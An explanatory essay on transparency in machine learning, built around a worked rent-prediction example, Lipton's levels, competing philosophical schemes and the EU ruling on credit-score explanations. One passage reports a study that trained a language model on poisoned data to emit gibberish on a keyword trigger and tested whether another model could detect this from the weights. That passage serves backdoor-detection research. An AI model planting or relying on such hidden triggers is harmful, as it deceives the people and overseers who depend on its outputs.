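# What transparency in machine learning refers to: the learning algorithm, the whole model, its parts and its parameters

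## The parts of a machine learning system that can be explained

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Banks use such rules to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to estimate risks, and chatbots use them to pick the next word. People call a machine learning system transparent when they can understand how it works. But the system has several parts, and someone may understand one well and another hardly at all.

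The training data are the examples the system learns from. The model family is the set of rules that the designer allows, such as all straight lines. The loss is a formula that scores how badly a rule fits the examples, and the learning algorithm is the procedure that searches the family for a rule with a low loss. Parameters are the numbers in the rule that this search sets. The trained model is the fixed function that results from the search, and it turns input variables, such as age or income, into an output.

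### A line through four flats

Suppose a landlord wants to predict monthly rent from floor area and has four flats to learn from. The figures are invented.

| Floor area (m²) | Rooms | Actual rent (€) | Rent on the fitted line (€) | Error (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 660 | 680 | −20 |
| 70 | 2 | 900 | 860 | 40 |
| 90 | 3 | 1,020 | 1,040 | −20 |

If we ignore the rooms for now, the model family is every line of the form rent = a + b × area, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The learning algorithm, least squares, finds the a and b that minimize this sum.

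The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. The mean area is 60 and the mean rent is 770. Multiplying each flat's distance from the mean area by its distance from the mean rent, and adding up the results, gives 8,100 + 1,100 + 1,300 + 7,500 = 18,000. The squared distances from the mean area add up to 900 + 100 + 100 + 900 = 2,000. The slope b is 18,000 / 2,000 = 9, and a is 770 − 9 × 60 = 230.

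The trained model is rent = 230 + 9 × area, which gives 230 + 720 = €950 for a flat of 80 m². Its loss is 2,400. Another line that looks just as sensible, 200 + 10 × area, has a loss of 8,000.

Four questions can be put to this model, or to any other:

- Can a person follow the whole calculation, from input to output?
- Does each number in the model mean something?
- Does anyone know how training arrived at the numbers, and would another run arrive at the same ones?
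- Do the quantities in the model match concepts that people already have?

The first three correspond roughly to the levels of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016): the whole model, its parts and the learning algorithm.

A reader can follow the rent line's calculation with one multiplication and one addition, and can see just as clearly where 230 and 9 come from. The loss plotted against a and b forms a bowl with a single lowest point as long as the flats are not all the same size, so anyone who runs least squares on these four flats will get those values.

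Meaning takes more care. The 9 is a price in euros per square metre. The 230 is, literally, the rent of a flat with no floor at all, and at best it stands for some fixed charge. Even the 9 depends on what else is in the model. Add the number of rooms as a second input variable and least squares returns

rent = 250 + 12 × area − 100 × rooms.

This fits better, with a loss of 400, but a square metre now adds €12 to the rent and an extra room *lowers* it by €100. The −100 makes sense because it compares two flats of equal area, one of which is divided into more rooms. The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* gives a similar example with house prices and notes that a coefficient applies only when the other inputs stay fixed, which in real housing they often do not. Lipton makes the same point about medicine, where vaccination may be associated with higher or lower flu risk depending on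 whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency.

Whether a model's quantities are familiar concepts is a separate question from whether they are clearly defined. Area, rooms and rent are all familiar, but the model could instead use a new quantity, equal to the floor area minus 8⅓ m² for every room. The model rent = 250 + 12 × (new quantity) gives exactly the same predictions as before. The new quantity is clearly defined, but tenants don't use it when looking for a flat.

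### The same questions for a large neural network

A neural network is a longer chain of similar arithmetic. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights are parameters. The usual learning algorithms are forms of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

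Apertus 1.5 is a pair of language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, described by a group of Swiss public institutions in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). No single step of their calculations is harder than those in the rent model, but there are too many steps for a person to work through. The smaller model needs very roughly one multiplication per parameter to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. At one multiplication a second, that would take more than two centuries.

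A model's size alone does not prevent people from explaining its parts. Nobody can grasp a linear model with a thousand inputs as a whole, but anyone can look up one coefficient and say what it does, with the caveat that this depends on the other inputs. In a neural network, the dependence on other parts is much greater. A weight in a middle layer scales the output of a unit whose own role depends on thousands of earlier weights, and the effect of that scaled output depends on all the later ones. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that researchers understand those lines. The same researchers can only point to the weights when asked how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

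Recent attempts to have large language models read weights directly have had mixed results. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters, but no way to run them. The model did local arithmetic well. For example, it correctly worked out that training had stopped after about three updates in some networks. But it mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on photographs of animals. These were mostly single runs with one model, so they provide little evidence about what the best possible reader could do.

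How training produced the parameter values can be partly explained. The Apertus code is public, and each update follows a known formula, but only an experiment can show whether a second run would give the same model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested this on smaller language models, of 14 to 410 million parameters. It compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, with the same code, settings and source text. Only the random seed differed, which sets the starting weights and how the text is divided into batches. Overall accuracy was similar across runs, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size. Runs agreed less on individual multiple-choice answers, with agreement settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

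Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models from this same collection assign to the next token. Early in training the runs became more alike, since all of them were learning little more than word frequencies. They became less alike as they began to use context, even though all of them were getting better at prediction. The larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. On rare tokens, the runs ended up less alike than they had started. The trend with size doesn't establish how closely two runs of a 70-billion-parameter model would agree, but none of these results resembles the single answer that least squares gives.

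The words that go into a language model and come out of it are familiar to everyone, but what happens in between has no labels, and a reader can easily supply the wrong ones. Ahmed shows this with a classifier for a well-known set of photographs, which had one group of outputs for vehicles and another for animals. After Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the two groups correctly from the weights, but every pair of classes it then named was wrong because its names followed the data set's usual order.

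A network's parts can also be easier to explain than the process that produced them. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to write out the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. About 4% of the weights were nonzero. Two AI models then independently translated the network into ordinary program code, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In the first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and four calculate where it will come down. The second layer steers the paddle to that spot. These parts have clear, familiar meanings, whereas an ordinary trained network of the same shape uses nearly all its weights and comes with no such plan of what each part does. It is much less clear how Astra arrived at the weights,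 since its reasoning is hidden, and three attempts produced networks that scored 514, 550 and 307.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

The four questions are about transparency, which concerns how the model works. Lipton treats a system's ability to give reasons for its output separately, as post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation is further information about a model's outputs, produced after training, and it may not explain how the model works.

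Suppose a tenant asks why the rent model prices an 80 m² flat at €950, and the landlord replies that a 70 m² flat rents for €900 and a 90 m² flat for €1,020. The reply is true and probably helpful, but the comparison is not part of the model's calculation, which was 230 + 9 × 80. The landlord could have given the same reply if the model had calculated €950 in a different way.

One common form of post-hoc explanation is to show similar cases. Another is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. The map holds only for that image, and Lipton warns that altering a single pixel may produce a very different one. A third form is text. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses the actions in a game and a second model, trained on what human players said about their own play, generates the explanations. This training rewards explanations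 that sound like a human player's, even if they don't describe what the first model did.

Post-hoc explanations are useful because they work on models that nobody can read, so the designer need not give up accuracy to get them. A doctor may also learn something from a similar case, however the model found it. Lipton concedes that the boundary between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not sharp, since some post-hoc methods try to establish what particular parameters do. The danger is that people will choose explanations for how satisfying they are. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where officials have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when those terms disguised discrimination. A plausible explanation needs checking against the model's mechanism, which is hard to do when the model is opaque.

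### Access and understanding

Much public argument about transparency is about access to the weights, code and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of release options, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and modify. In between are "open-weight" models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, whose developers publish the parameters but not the training code or data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that weights alone are not enough to study a language model meaningfully, because its training data and procedures are part of what is being studied.

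Apertus 1.5 is one of the most open language models. Its developers released the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code and recipes, and they list openly available sources for all the training data. But they write in their report, "We do not claim to understand the internal behavior of the released models." They add that benchmarks measure how often the models fail without explaining why.

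Understanding a learning process requires more than access to it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) offers a practical test of whether someone understands the process, which is that they can foresee the general character of its results without doing the exact calculation, and can steer it. Fitting the rent line meets this test. If the rent of the 70 m² flat rises from €900 to €940, anyone can see that the line must get steeper, because that flat is larger than average. (The new line is 228 + 9.2 × area.) For neural networks, Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang in which a change to one training image, too small to see, flipped the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The researchers had the data, the code and the weights, but they could not have foreseen this by looking at the image.

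Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because the sensitivity behind it is part of how neural networks learn. Lillicrap and Kording reach a similar view for a different reason. Three rules are enough for unbeatable noughts and crosses, but nobody has found a short description of how to play Go well, and a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has to store a great many facts that cannot be compressed. Both arguments count against a compact account of the whole network. They are weaker against an account of one behaviour, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find a useful language for describing trained networks.

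Partial explanations vary a good deal in depth. Goworek and colleagues trained two small language models, one of them on data that taught it to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Given only the weights, Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs but never found the keyword or described the behaviour. The Apertus developers explained a narrower problem more fully. Their probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, failed to detect when the 8-billion-parameter model was making things up, although the same method worked on a comparable Llama model. Xu and colleagues traced the failure to the size of the internal signals, which grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After they corrected for this, the probe scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

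## Lipton's three levels of transparency and how later authors changed them

In 2016 researchers often described their models as interpretable without defining the word. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on the definition but nobody had written it down, or the word was ill-defined and claims of interpretability had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the second.

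Researchers disagreed about why models should be interpretable. Some wanted a reason to trust a model, while others hoped it would reveal causes in the data or wanted to check its decisions for discrimination. According to Lipton, these motives arise because the quantity that training optimizes leaves out something people care about. A company may want its hiring decisions to be ethical and legal as well as productive, but it cannot easily write ethics or legality into a loss function. The kind of understanding people need depends on what was left out. A proof that training always reaches the same solution helps an engineer who refits a model every night, but not a rejected applicant who wants to contest the decision.

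Lipton concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in what sense. Lipton proposed three levels of transparency: simulatability for the whole model, decomposability for its parts, and algorithmic transparency for the learning algorithm. Lipton's later revision of the paper in *Communications of the ACM* keeps all three almost unchanged.

### Simulatability

A model is simulatable if a person, given the input data and parameters, can work through every calculation behind the output in a reasonable time. Lipton also describes simulatability as being able to contemplate the entire model at once, which is stricter. *Scope of Interpretability* adopts the stricter version and suggests that nobody can picture even a linear model with five input variables, because the picture would need more than three dimensions. Yet a person can calculate that model's output by hand in a minute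 or two. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel also distinguishes contemplating a model from stepping through it.

Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the amount of calculation behind one output, so stepping through a model can mean reading all of it or working out a single output. His example is the decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. If every case passes through 20 questions, a full tree contains 1,048,575 questions. At one question a second, a person could work out the output for one case in 20 seconds but would need about 12 days to read the whole tree.

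Conversely, a model can be easy to memorize but take a long time to work through by hand. For example, a model might estimate a river's normal level by adding 0.9 times yesterday's estimate to 0.1 times today's reading. It has only one parameter, but calculating today's estimate from ten years of daily readings takes about 3,650 updates.

Creel objects that a person who traces one path through a model learns little about the whole. The only path simple enough to trace might be the one that immediately produces an error message. Lipton could require that a person be able to trace every path, and Creel allows that this may be what Lipton meant. But the number of possible inputs is usually unlimited, so nobody can check them all. A person would need to know how the parts work together, and Creel thinks that this, rather than the ability to trace paths, is the knowledge worth having. The objection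 is clearly right for the tree. Someone who has followed 20 questions knows why one patient received a certain score, but almost nothing about the other million or so possible routes.

Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but argues that human limits are narrow enough to keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. Within that range, one reader could still accept a minute and another a week, which is about ten thousand times as long. But under any reading of "reasonable", the rent line passes and a language model with billions of parameters fails.

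### Decomposability

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a medical decision tree, one question might select patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. In a linear model, a coefficient might represent how strongly an input is associated with the output. Even a tree with a million questions is decomposable if each question makes sense to a reader.

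The inputs must also make sense, and Lipton notes that this rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. An engineered input is a quantity calculated from the raw data, such as the logarithm of the ratio between two blood readings, averaged over six hours. A doctor may be unable to interpret the coefficient on such a quantity, even if the coefficient is precise.

Creel complains that Lipton never says what kind of explanation is good enough. Because it also matters who receives the explanation, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define explainability relative to an audience in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works. They point out that even logistic regression, one of the simplest models for yes-or-no predictions, may need charts or other aids when the audience has no training in statistics. In one study they cite,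 people estimated the outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw results as probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies, such as 3 out of 100, even though the model's parts were equally well defined in both conditions.

### Algorithmic transparency

Lipton's remaining level concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface, such as the bowl-shaped loss in the rent example, and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. This matters most when a system retrains itself automatically and nobody inspects each new model.

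The proof that the parameters are unique holds only under certain conditions. If the landlord records each flat's area in both square metres and square feet and feeds both into the model, least squares can split the price of floor space between the two coefficients in infinitely many ways, all of which give the same predictions for real flats. Someone who understands the algorithm knows this in advance and can fix it by dropping one of the columns.

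Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning lacked this kind of transparency because researchers did not understand how its powerful training methods worked and could not guarantee that they would succeed on a new problem. He added that humans have none of the three kinds.

"Learning-algorithm transparency" would have been a clearer name for this level, because "algorithmic" could just as well describe the trained model.

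### Why linear models are not automatically interpretable

Many researchers assumed that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Lipton accepts this for the transparency of the learning algorithm, but rejects it for the transparency of the whole model and of its parts.

Simulatability depends on size. A linear model with 10,000 input variables needs 10,000 multiplications for one output, which would take a person about 28 hours at ten seconds each. A neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 parameters and needs nine multiplications, which would take a minute and a half at the same pace. Lipton makes the same point about size for long lists of rules and deep decision trees. A model's type alone therefore doesn't make it simulatable, although small models of a given type may be.

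Lipton writes that choosing between linear and deep models often means a trade-off between learning-algorithm transparency and decomposability, which depends on the inputs. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data that people understand, such as the readings in a patient's record, while linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to reach similar accuracy. Using clinical records with missing measurements, Lipton and two colleagues found that linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks, which process a series of readings step by step, only by losing decomposability.

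This description overstates how decomposable deep networks are. By Lipton's definition, a decomposable model needs intuitive parameters and calculations as well as intuitive inputs, and familiar inputs don't explain a weight in a middle layer. Heavily engineered features can make a linear model less decomposable than Lipton's definition requires, but that doesn't make a deep network decomposable. Still, knowing that a model is linear doesn't establish whether anyone can follow it or say what its parts mean.

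### How "algorithmic transparency" changed its meaning

*Scope of Interpretability*, like Lipton, applies algorithm transparency to the learning algorithm, but sets a weaker requirement. It describes algorithm transparency as knowledge of how an algorithm learns from data and what kinds of relationship it can pick up, which requires no knowledge of any particular trained model. For example, someone may know that networks for classifying images learn to detect edges in their lowest layers. This is knowledge about the learning algorithm, but it is much weaker than a proof that training converges.

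Barredo Arrieta and colleagues keep Lipton's three names but apply algorithmic transparency to the trained model. They define it as the user's ability to understand how a model produces an output from its input. Their example, however, is still about training. They write that a linear model is transparent because people can understand its error surface, and that this lets the user understand how the model will act in every situation.

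The second half of that sentence does not follow from the first. In the rent example, the bowl shows why least squares arrives at 230 and 9. A reader can work out what the model will predict for a flat of 80 m² from the line, without knowing about the bowl. For a linear model the confusion does little harm, because a person can usually understand both the algorithm and the model.

A third meaning comes from journalism and public policy. Also in 2016, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska wrote about "algorithmic transparency" in the news media, meaning that the factors behind an algorithm's decisions should be disclosed to the people who use it, regulate it or are affected by its results. The phrase also appears in the name of the EU's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. The article *Seeing without knowing* criticises the assumption that being able to see a system means being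 able to know how it works and govern it.

A small example shows how the three meanings differ. Suppose a letting agency sets rents by genetic programming, a method that Creel describes. The computer starts with a large pool of random rules, tests them, keeps the best, swaps pieces between them, makes random changes and repeats the process. After one night it stops with this rule for the four flats in the rent example: the rent is €500, plus €160 for each room after the first, plus €240 if the flat is larger than 60 m².

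Anyone can follow this rule from input to output, so it meets the definition of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. It doesn't meet Lipton's, because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best rule, or to find the same rule if it is run again. On another night, it might stop at a supplement of €200 instead of €240. Both rules have a loss of 1,600 on the four flats, but the price of a two-room flat of 80 m² is €860 with the €200 supplement and €900 with the €240 one. Neither search finds the €220 supplement, which would halve the loss. Whether the rule is transparent in the policy sense depends only on whether the agency publishes it.

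Conversely, the language model Apertus 1.5 does well on disclosure, but nobody can follow its calculation as a whole or prove which parameters its training will reach.

Recent work still mixes these meanings. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) use all three within about a page of *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, a guide for teachers and software developers that follows Lipton's taxonomy. They describe transparency in general as the disclosure of technical properties. They then tie algorithmic transparency to the learning algorithm, but define it as how far people can understand that algorithm's "inner workings and decision-making processes". In their example, a system warns teachers which students may fail a physics exam, and the trained model, not the learning algorithm, makes the decisions about students.

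Kieser and colleagues later added notes correcting other parts of their account of Lipton. They had put "explainability" at the top of the taxonomy, where Lipton has "interpretability", and had used "interpretability" mainly for post-hoc explanations. They did not change their definition of algorithmic transparency. One chapter cannot show how common the mixture is, and other recent authors avoid it. Stein and Raidl (2026), for instance, use the term "learning opacity", which can only refer to training.

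### Whether the levels are nested

Lipton presents the three levels side by side. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nest them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. If they are right, a person who has checked that a model is simulatable doesn't need to check the other two levels.

A short formula with anonymous inputs seems to refute the first part of the claim:

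score = 3 + 2 × V1 − 5 × V2

With V1 = 4 and V2 = 1, the score is 3 + (2 × 4) − (5 × 1) = 6. Anyone can work this out and hold the whole formula in mind. But if the owner of the data has removed the variable names to protect a trade secret, nobody outside the company can tell what the 2 or the −5 means, or whether a high score is good. The formula is then simulatable but not decomposable by Lipton's definitions.

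Barredo Arrieta and colleagues can answer this because they include readable inputs in their definition of simulatability. In their overview of model types, a linear model is simulatable only if people can read its input variables and the interactions among them are few. The anonymous formula is then neither simulatable nor decomposable, so the levels remain nested, but only by definition. The revised terms also no longer have a name for the property that the formula clearly has and a network with a billion parameters lacks.

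The link to algorithmic transparency also depends on how that term is defined. The agency's rent rule is easy to simulate and each part has a plain meaning, but the search that produced it is not guaranteed to reach the same rule twice. The rule is therefore a counterexample under Lipton's definition. The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote is a similar case from practice, since its parts have clear meanings but the reasoning behind its weights remains hidden. Neither is a counterexample under the definition that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use, because anyone who can work through a model already understands how it gets from input to output.

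Their treatment of decision trees confirms that they use a single scale. They call a small tree simulatable and a larger one only decomposable. If the tree grows further and its questions combine variables in complex ways, they call it only algorithmically transparent, which means that people need mathematical tools to analyse it. They do not consider how the tree was trained when they grade it.

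The same is true of their treatment of nearest-neighbour models, which give a new case the most common class among the stored cases most similar to it. Such a model has hardly any training to understand, since it just stores the examples. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues grade it by the number of neighbours, the variables and the measure of similarity, all of which concern the prediction. Their nesting is therefore a reasonable ranking of how hard trained models are to read, but it gives no reason to think that anyone understands the training process that produced a readable model.

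### Creel's three forms and the two algorithms

Creel starts from scientific computing in general, which includes programs that involve no learning, such as climate simulations. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries it out. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

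Creel concludes that none of the three forms guarantees any other. Climate models accumulate kludges, local fixes that make the software work but have no theoretical basis, and these can obscure which algorithm the whole program follows. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey knew which calculation they wanted, but they discovered coding errors in how two standard software packages performed it only when they compared the packages. Even correct code can give wrong results when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the program will not reveal this.

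That conclusion doesn't directly refute the way Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nest the levels, because Creel divides transparency differently. She thinks structural transparency captures the best of simulatability and decomposability. Run transparency has no equivalent in Lipton, who treats a trained model as a mathematical function and doesn't discuss the machine that computes it.

In a footnote, Creel observes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system has learned. Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" for the first, while computer scientists look for transparency of both. This explains how the term's meaning could shift without anyone noticing. Creel's own term, "functional transparency", has the same ambiguity because it covers both algorithms, and she encourages others to subdivide it where necessary. Her discussion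 of deep networks shows why they should. She concludes that these networks lack functional transparency, even though she finds, like Lillicrap and Kording, that researchers understand the learning algorithm but not the learned one.

### How a network learned and what it learned

The philosopher Boge makes a similar division for deep neural networks, between how-opacity and what-opacity. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, quotes Boge's definition of how-opacity, which concerns the way a network automatically changes its function in response to data. What-opacity concerns what the network has learned. Boge holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity. Someone might have a complete record of every weight update and still not know which pattern in the data the finished network relies on.

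Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, describes Boge's what-opacity as a lack of insight into what a model represents, and his how-opacity as a lack of insight into how it *operates*. This description of how-opacity suggests the finished model, whereas Boge's definition is about training. The meaning of "how-opacity" has therefore shifted in the same way as that of "algorithmic transparency".

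Greif is concerned that authors write about opacity without saying whether they mean opacity in the computation or in the model's relation to the world. The two often occur together, but people may understand the predictions of an internally opaque model, or know a lot about a model's inner workings without knowing what it represents. For example, a weather model could predict rain from a quantity that engineers can calculate exactly but that doesn't correspond to anything a meteorologist recognises. Lipton's levels cover this case only partly, by requiring that each part of a decomposable model have an intuitive explanation.

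Søgaard separates training from prediction more explicitly. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from the training data. Søgaard compares this distinction to two ways a doctor might explain a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that the symptoms are identical to those of earlier cancer patients.

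### Søgaard's test of five properties

Søgaard then asks which properties of deep networks are enough to cause each kind of opacity. The test is to add one property to a model that everyone considers transparent and judge whether the model becomes opaque. The starting models are small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier for film reviews might count how often each word occurs in positive and in negative reviews, then combine these frequencies to classify a new review.

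| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? | Søgaard's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | Yes | No | Nobody can weigh a million word frequencies at once, but each one still comes from a simple count |
| Continuity: values on a continuous scale | No | No | Naive Bayes already uses probabilities, and small versions are easy to understand |
| Nonlinearity: outputs that do not change in proportion to inputs | No | No | Small decision trees are nonlinear, and a common network function works like a tax threshold |
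| Instrumentality: internal quantities with no defined meaning | No | No | People often combine variables, as when mass stands for volume times density |
| Incrementality: learning from small batches in sequence | No | Yes, unless there is a guarantee of convergence | The final parameters can depend on the order of the examples |

Søgaard uses a thought experiment to show that incrementality cannot cause inference-opacity. With extraordinary luck, a network's random starting weights could be identical to those of a trained network. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to read, although one has not been trained on any data. So a network's history does not affect how readable it is.

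A perceptron, a very simple neural network, shows how the order of training examples can matter. The perceptron in this example multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the results and answers yes if the sum is above zero. Both weights start at zero. Training adds each input to its weight when the perceptron wrongly answers no, and subtracts it when the perceptron wrongly answers yes. The correct answer is yes for the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), and no for (−1, −1).

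If (1, 2) comes first, the sum is 0, the output is wrong, and the weights become (1, 2). The perceptron then classifies the other two examples correctly and training is over. If (2, 1) comes first, training ends with the weights (2, 1), which also classify all three examples correctly. But the two perceptrons classify the new input (1, −1) differently. The first calculates 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs no, while the second calculates 2 − 1 = 1 and outputs yes.

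This model has only two parameters, so a person can easily simulate it. Søgaard nevertheless counts perceptrons as training-opaque, because a person who sees only the final weights cannot recover the order of the training examples. Creel mentions perceptrons as networks simple enough for researchers to have formal guarantees about their performance and what they can learn. Both are right, because Lipton's questions about whether training converges and whether its solution is unique can have different answers for the same algorithm. Learning step by step does not always cause training opacity. Søgaard mentions ID5R, an algorithm that builds a decision tree incrementally but is guaranteed to produce the same tree whatever the order of the examples.

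The results for size and incrementality are convincing. The result for instrumentality is weaker, because the example is too easy. Mass is a familiar quantity with a name, so using it in a model raises no concern. The hidden units of a network may combine their inputs into quantities that people have never used. A small decision tree that tests whether 0.37 × age − 1.2 × income is above 4 remains easy to follow, but it is hard to say what that expression measures.

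Søgaard would reply that combinations become hard to understand only when they involve many variables, so size is again the cause. He proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits that he cannot prove size is the only cause. Whether the anonymous formula is a counterexample depends on what "saying why" a model gives an output means. If it only means following the calculation, the formula is transparent and the hypothesis looks safe. If it also means knowing what the quantities stand for, the formula is opaque, though it has only three numbers and two unnamed variables.

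Another objection is that deep networks have all these properties at once, and that the combination might matter even where a single property does not. Søgaard answers that some networks don't use nonlinear functions or continuous values, and that other methods combine size, instrumentality and incrementality but are not generally considered opaque. His example is online random forests, which are large collections of decision trees that keep learning as data arrive. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, however, say that combining trees in this way destroys every kind of transparency. This disagreement is a problem for the test, which relies throughout on experts' judgement of when a model has become opaque.

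### Where the schemes line up

The schemes agree more on separating training from the trained model than on how to divide up the trained model, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues have no level for training alone. Even where two schemes seem to match, their authors may relate them differently. Søgaard places both training-opacity and inference-opacity under Creel's functional form, whereas Boge allows that how-opacity may involve all three of Creel's forms. Søgaard also notes that inference-opacity is not quite the same as Boge's what-opacity, because Boge considers what-opacity unique to deep networks and researchers commonly find other kinds of model inference-opaque.

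| Scheme | Whole trained model | Parts of the model | Learning algorithm | Where it does not align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency | No level for a particular run or for disclosure |
| *Scope of Interpretability* | Global, holistic interpretability | Global interpretability on a modular level | Algorithm transparency | Adds explanations of single predictions and groups of predictions, and Lipton treats local explanations as post-hoc |
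| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Simulatability, with readable inputs required | Decomposability | No separate level | "Algorithmic transparency" means understanding how the model turns inputs into outputs |
| Creel | Functional transparency of the learned algorithm; structural transparency | Structural transparency | Functional transparency of the learning algorithm | Run transparency covers hardware and data, which Lipton leaves out |
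| Boge | What-opacity, in part | No separate level | How-opacity | What-opacity is about what the network has learned from the data, even if people can trace the calculation |
| Søgaard | Inference-opacity | No separate level | Training-opacity | Training-opacity is about where one model's parameters came from, and can persist when there are guarantees about the algorithm |

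## German and Austrian credit scores: explaining the decision, the formula or its origin

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the company had reached this result. Her dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, set out what a company must explain about an automated decision.

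CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The company sued, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her, and an Austrian federal court ruled against the company in October 2019. The company had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. It had also sent her a score showing *very good* credit standing, which could hardly explain the refusal.

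The 2019 ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough to comply. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to help determine what the company had to disclose. The expert wanted the company to give CK the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had disclosed the rule it actually used.

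With this information CK could have repeated the calculation herself, if the formula was short enough. The expert was asking for what Lipton calls simulatability. The Vienna court also asked the Court of Justice whether Dun & Bradstreet had to explain where its parameters and input variables came from, which the formula does not show.

### The "procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It held on 27 February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. It took these words partly from the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR, which use terms meaning "procedure" and "principles" where the English version has "logic".

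The explanation must be concise and easy to understand because CK needs it to exercise rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. That article lets people who are subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects give their view of it and contest it, which they can't do usefully without knowing the reasons. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would help CK. It also ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so a lender can't avoid the duty by choosing a model that nobody can follow.

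The Court was concerned with what the customer would understand. That standard differs from simulatability and is closer to explainability as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation telling CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For the rent line, it could be that a flat 10 m² smaller would cost €90 less. Such a statement is short and gives people something to change or dispute. A company can produce it by changing an input and running the model again, even if nobody understands how the model works, so it counts as a post-hoc explanation in Lipton's scheme. Unlike the landlord's comparison with two other flats, it is a fact about how the model behaves, and an expert can repeat the test.

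Counterfactuals can still mislead. Suppose a lender rejects everyone who has both moved house and changed jobs within the past year. The lender chooses whether to tell an applicant who has done both that she would have got the loan if she had not moved, or that she would have got it if she had kept her job. Both statements are true, but she can't work out the rule from either one alone.

The word "actually" mattered most for CK. The Court held that if the Vienna court confirmed that her score did not match the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had arrived at the result the operator used, and why that result differed from the one it had sent her. A convincing account of some other calculation would not be enough, so the ruling gives some protection against the merely satisfying explanations that worried Lipton.

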